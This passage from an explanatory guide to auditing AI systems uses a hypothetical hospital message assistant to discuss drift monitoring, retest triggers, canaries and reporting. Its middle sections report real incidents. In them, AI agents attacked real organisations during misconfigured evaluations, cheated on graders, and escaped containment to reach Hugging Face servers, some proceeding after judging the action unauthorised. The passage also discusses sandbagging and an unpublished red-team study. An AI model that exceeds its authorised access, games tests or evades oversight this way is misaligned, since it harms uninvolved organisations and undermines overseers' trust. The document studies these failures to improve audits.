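| The assistant misses 4.2% of urgent messages overall | Same model, standing instructions and filter settings; patients dictate less than 28% of messages | Notice from the developer, a fixed set of test messages every morning, a weekly count of dictated messages |
| The lookup tool returns only the logged-in patient's record | Same tool and access rights | Change log |
| Fault reports reach the safety officer within 24 hours | Same phone line, officer and weekend cover | Staff directory, a monthly test call |

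Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to make assurance lapse automatically. In live certification, the parties keep a current record of the conditions, and a material change flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. The other way is to set an expiry date. Only passes should lapse like this. If failures lapsed too, the hospital could clear its record with a trivial update, so a failure should stand until a retest shows the fault is gone.

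Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing elements, such as settings, continuously. A retest can be limited to the claims a change affects. A new filter affects claims (a) and (b), about missed messages and disclosed records, while a new safety officer affects only claim (c), about fault reports and the off switch.

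It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues note that there are no agreed thresholds for AI. The hospital could set its own by experiment. Suppose it runs the same 500 messages twice through the unchanged assistant, and three answers differ by chance. If 30 differ after an update, that is ten times the normal variation and justifies a retest, even if the miss rate is the same.

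If the certificate lapses automatically after a change to the system, the hospital might postpone an urgent security repair to keep it. The auditor can reduce the incentive to delay by marking the finding "not yet retested" and allowing a few weeks for the retest. If the developer gives advance notice, the auditor can also test a new version before patients use it.

### Changes in users and data

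The system can stay the same while its users change. A common way to monitor this is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of cases with the mix in a reference period. If category $i$ had a share $e_i$ of the cases in the reference period and has a share $a_i$ now, then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. By convention, a value above 0.25 counts as an alarm.

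Suppose that 20% of the hospital's messages were dictated during the audit, and 50% are dictated a year later. Typed messages have then fallen from 80% to 50%, so

$$\mathrm{PSI} = 0.3 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} - 0.3 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.275 + 0.141 \approx 0.42,$$

well above the alarm level.

The index detects changes in inputs, not errors. With the miss rates from the earlier dictation example, the assistant's overall miss rate exceeds the 5% limit once patients dictate about 28% of their messages, but the index is then only about 0.04. It doesn't reach the customary alarm value of 0.25 until patients dictate about 43% of messages, when the miss rate is already 6.4%. The hospital would do better to set its alarm at the 28% dictation share that the audit identified.

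A high index can also come from a harmless change. If the share of messages sent from the phone app rather than the website rose from 20% to 50%, the index would again be 0.42, but an assistant that reads both equally well would miss no more than before. If only the right answers change, as in the earlier drug warning example, the index stays at zero.

The formula fails when a new kind of case appears. For example, if the reference period contained no messages in Portuguese, the formula divides by zero as soon as one arrives. Analysts can avoid this by merging rare languages into an "other" category, but they may then miss the new language.

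Someone still has to label messages to detect errors, but the index can help the hospital decide which ones. If dictation is rising, nurses can label a random sample of dictated messages, where misses are most common, and the auditor can keep updating the betting score from the previous section with the results.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when something in the material suggests a test, such as a patient named "Test Patient 14". Brundage and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. A model could also be more careful because a task looks like an assessment, or careless because the task doesn't seem real. A test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

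In July 2026, Anthropic examined the records of 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the models wrote in their reasoning as evidence accumulated that the systems were real.

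In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued, in two of them because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model also assumed its targets were simulated, but stopped when it realised that one was real.

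Anthropic cautions against firm conclusions because these were three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can affect its behaviour, and that this belief can be wrong. Here the models mistook real situations for tests, whereas auditors usually worry about a model that correctly recognises a test and behaves unusually well.

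During the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, most of OpenAI's agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They had read online that the grader also checked how a solution was found, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed this behaviour.

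The hospital's auditor can run matched pairs to find out whether cues matter. Suppose the auditor sends the same 400 hostile messages to two copies of the assistant, one holding obviously invented patients and the other holding patients with realistic names, histories and timestamps. If the first copy follows the hidden instructions 12 times and the second follows them 40 times, the first result is too favourable and the auditor should report the second. If the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can also search it for remarks about being tested, though a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

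Even good tests may not reproduce the situation that matters. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. These tests check for a known failure, and Anthropic says it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release.

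### Effects of the system on its users

People may also change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and feedback between people and AI can amplify biases. Vadlamani and colleagues list these among the reasons why tests before deployment are insufficient. Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments of its own. However, the live sepsis alerts described earlier illustrate the problem, because they may have prompted the orders that counted as signs of sepsis.

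At the hospital, nurses might at first reread the messages the assistant sorts as routine and catch half of its misses. If the assistant misses 4.2% of urgent messages, both miss 2.1%. A year later, the nurses might trust the assistant more and catch only a tenth of its misses, so both would miss 3.8%. Patients' urgent messages would then be overlooked nearly twice as often, although a retest of the assistant alone would give the same result as before.

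Patients adapt too. If they learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply, some will add them to routine requests, and the nurses will get more false alarms. If the developer retrains the assistant on the hospital's records, it may also learn to repeat its own mistakes, because any urgent message that it missed and nobody corrected will be labeled as routine.

Vadlamani and colleagues suggest measuring the risk from people and AI acting together, but note that no good benchmarks exist for this interaction. The hospital could measure how often an urgent message waits too long, whether staff or the assistant caused the delay. Nurses would label a random sample of all messages without seeing how the assistant sorted them, at launch, after three months and after a year. If the hospital introduced the assistant at some clinics later than at others, it could also separate the assistant's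 effect from changes that affect every clinic.

### Tuning to known tests

Vadlamani and colleagues would call an audit a success if developers use its findings to produce a model that then passes. This is reasonable only if the second audit uses new cases. Suppose the auditor gives the developer the dictated messages that the assistant missed, and the developer retrains the model on them. The miss rate for dictated messages falls from 12% to 2% on the original set. On a large new set it falls only to 11%, still above the 10% limit for groups, because the retraining mostly taught the model those particular messages.

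The auditor should therefore hand over some of the failures for repair and keep the rest for the retest. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. To help detect a breach, the auditor can put a canary in the test set, for example a random string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, its developer probably trained on the set. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the questions, because the developer could have removed the string first.

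A model can also find the answers to a test without its developer's help. OpenAI found that its agents' attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. A score on a public test may therefore reflect how well an agent searches for answers. Auditors should check how the agent solved a sample of the tasks before trusting the score.

### Findings that nobody publishes

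In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI products, including Meta's Llama model and a video avatar generator, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which drew on an August 2025 WIRED investigation. The participants also tested a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and found some of its categories too vague to use.

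The organisers completed a report, but it was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. These accounts of the motive come from unnamed sources, and NIST declined to comment. There is stronger evidence that the report remained unpublished, because a participant confirmed it in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025).

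The organisers later described the design of the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, October 2025). The paper reports that four companies volunteered their systems and that the organisers chose the testers from the 30 best performers in an online round with 457 participants. It attributes the exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and gives no count of the attacks. In November 2025, NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, but this covers a related pilot with seven other applications, including a meal planner.

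Company representatives attended the exercise, so they may have repaired the faults. Customers can't check whether they did, and other auditors can't try the same attacks on similar products. The number 139 doesn't help them much, because it doesn't show how many attempts were made or what harm each attack could do.

Selective publication, like testing until a good result appears, can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the assistant's true miss rate is 6% and the limit is 5%. If the hospital commissions three tests, each on 300 random urgent messages, and publishes only the best result, it has about a 63% chance of showing a rate within the limit. A public register that lists each audit before testing starts would show which reports were never published. The contract should also set a publication date and limit what the auditee can remove from the report.

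Publication can conflict with the need to keep tests secret. In August 2026, the US government agreed with leading AI companies on a voluntary framework that lets it review a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the government didn't plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds. A source told her that officials had not clearly defined which models count as state of the art or as a national security risk. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to tune a model to them, and some material on weapons should stay secret anyway, but secret criteria are harder to defend because outsiders can't tell what a pass means.

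### Tests that do damage

The more realistic a test is, the more it can harm people who never agreed to take part. In the most serious of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company. In another, malicious software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems it had not chosen as targets, including one at a security company.

The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody had checked every connection before the tests began. According to Nolan, Meta disclosed a similar incident a week later, also after a misconfiguration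 by Irregular.

The agents at OpenAI found their own way out of an environment meant to be closed. They gained control of servers at Hugging Face, obtained a limited amount of private data, and later got administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, and the evaluations resumed.

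Impossible tasks made matters worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and switched off important safeguards, then counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

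### Realism and containment

Testers have good reason to want realistic environments, because a model without internet access may fail at tasks it could do in use, and an artificial environment gives it more cues that it is being tested. But Anthropic holds that testing a model without the product's safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and it wants the field to discuss when internet access is worth the risk.

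The interests of outsiders should decide most cases. The auditee can accept a risk to its own systems, but not to a stranger's database that the test can reach. Testers should therefore make the contents of the test environment realistic and block its connections to the outside. At the hospital, the auditor can fill the test copy with convincing fictional patients and give it a mail server that records replies without sending them. Before the first attack, the auditor should try to reach an outside address from the copy and confirm that the attempt fails.

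Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents, and this is easy to do. But some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. If a test needs the live internet, the tester should allow only listed addresses and assign someone to watch the run and stop it if necessary.

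Both developers changed their procedures. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of the problem, and paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused some of its riskier training. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the evaluations with more controls, including a program that monitors for dangerous behaviour in real time. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 engineers to security work.

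OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all evaluations and reinforcement learning where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it bases this claim on a retrospective test, for which it already knew what to look for.

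Anthropic's explanation of its incidents also changed. On 30 July, the company called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, it also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An auditor who ended the investigation in July would have recommended repairs to the test environment and missed the problems in the models.

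### What the report must state

Readers can judge whether a finding still applies only if the report gives them enough detail. The table shows what the hospital's report might contain after its repairs.

| What to state | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model release of 4 May, with its standing instructions, filter settings and lookup tool; tests from 11 to 29 May |
| Conditions | Filters on; realistic invented patients for claim (b); an attacker with 300 attempts per record who knows how the filter works |
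| Coverage | 1,000 urgent messages, 200 of them dictated; 6,000 attack messages; one live exercise |
| Untested areas | Portuguese messages, photographs, dishonest staff |
| Severity | Serious: the assistant misses 30% of urgent messages that older patients dictate, about one a day |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, filter or lookup tool; 28% of messages dictated; a new safety officer; any disclosure of a record; 12 months |

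Severity needs its own entry because a rate doesn't measure it. The auditor should describe who could be harmed, how badly and how often, and whether staff could undo the damage. A missed request for an urgent prescription may leave a patient in discomfort for a day, while a missed heart attack may be fatal, but each counts as one miss in claim (a).

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain in the report why they left any area untested, for example because they lacked resources or were refused access. The hospital's board should treat these reasons differently, since more money would solve the first problem but not the second. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to include the level of assurance, the reasoning behind each conclusion, any reservations and recommended fixes. Under their proposal, the board would receive the full report and the public would receive a summary,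 with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The hospital's public summary should include the retest triggers, because a patient or nurse may notice a change before the auditor does.
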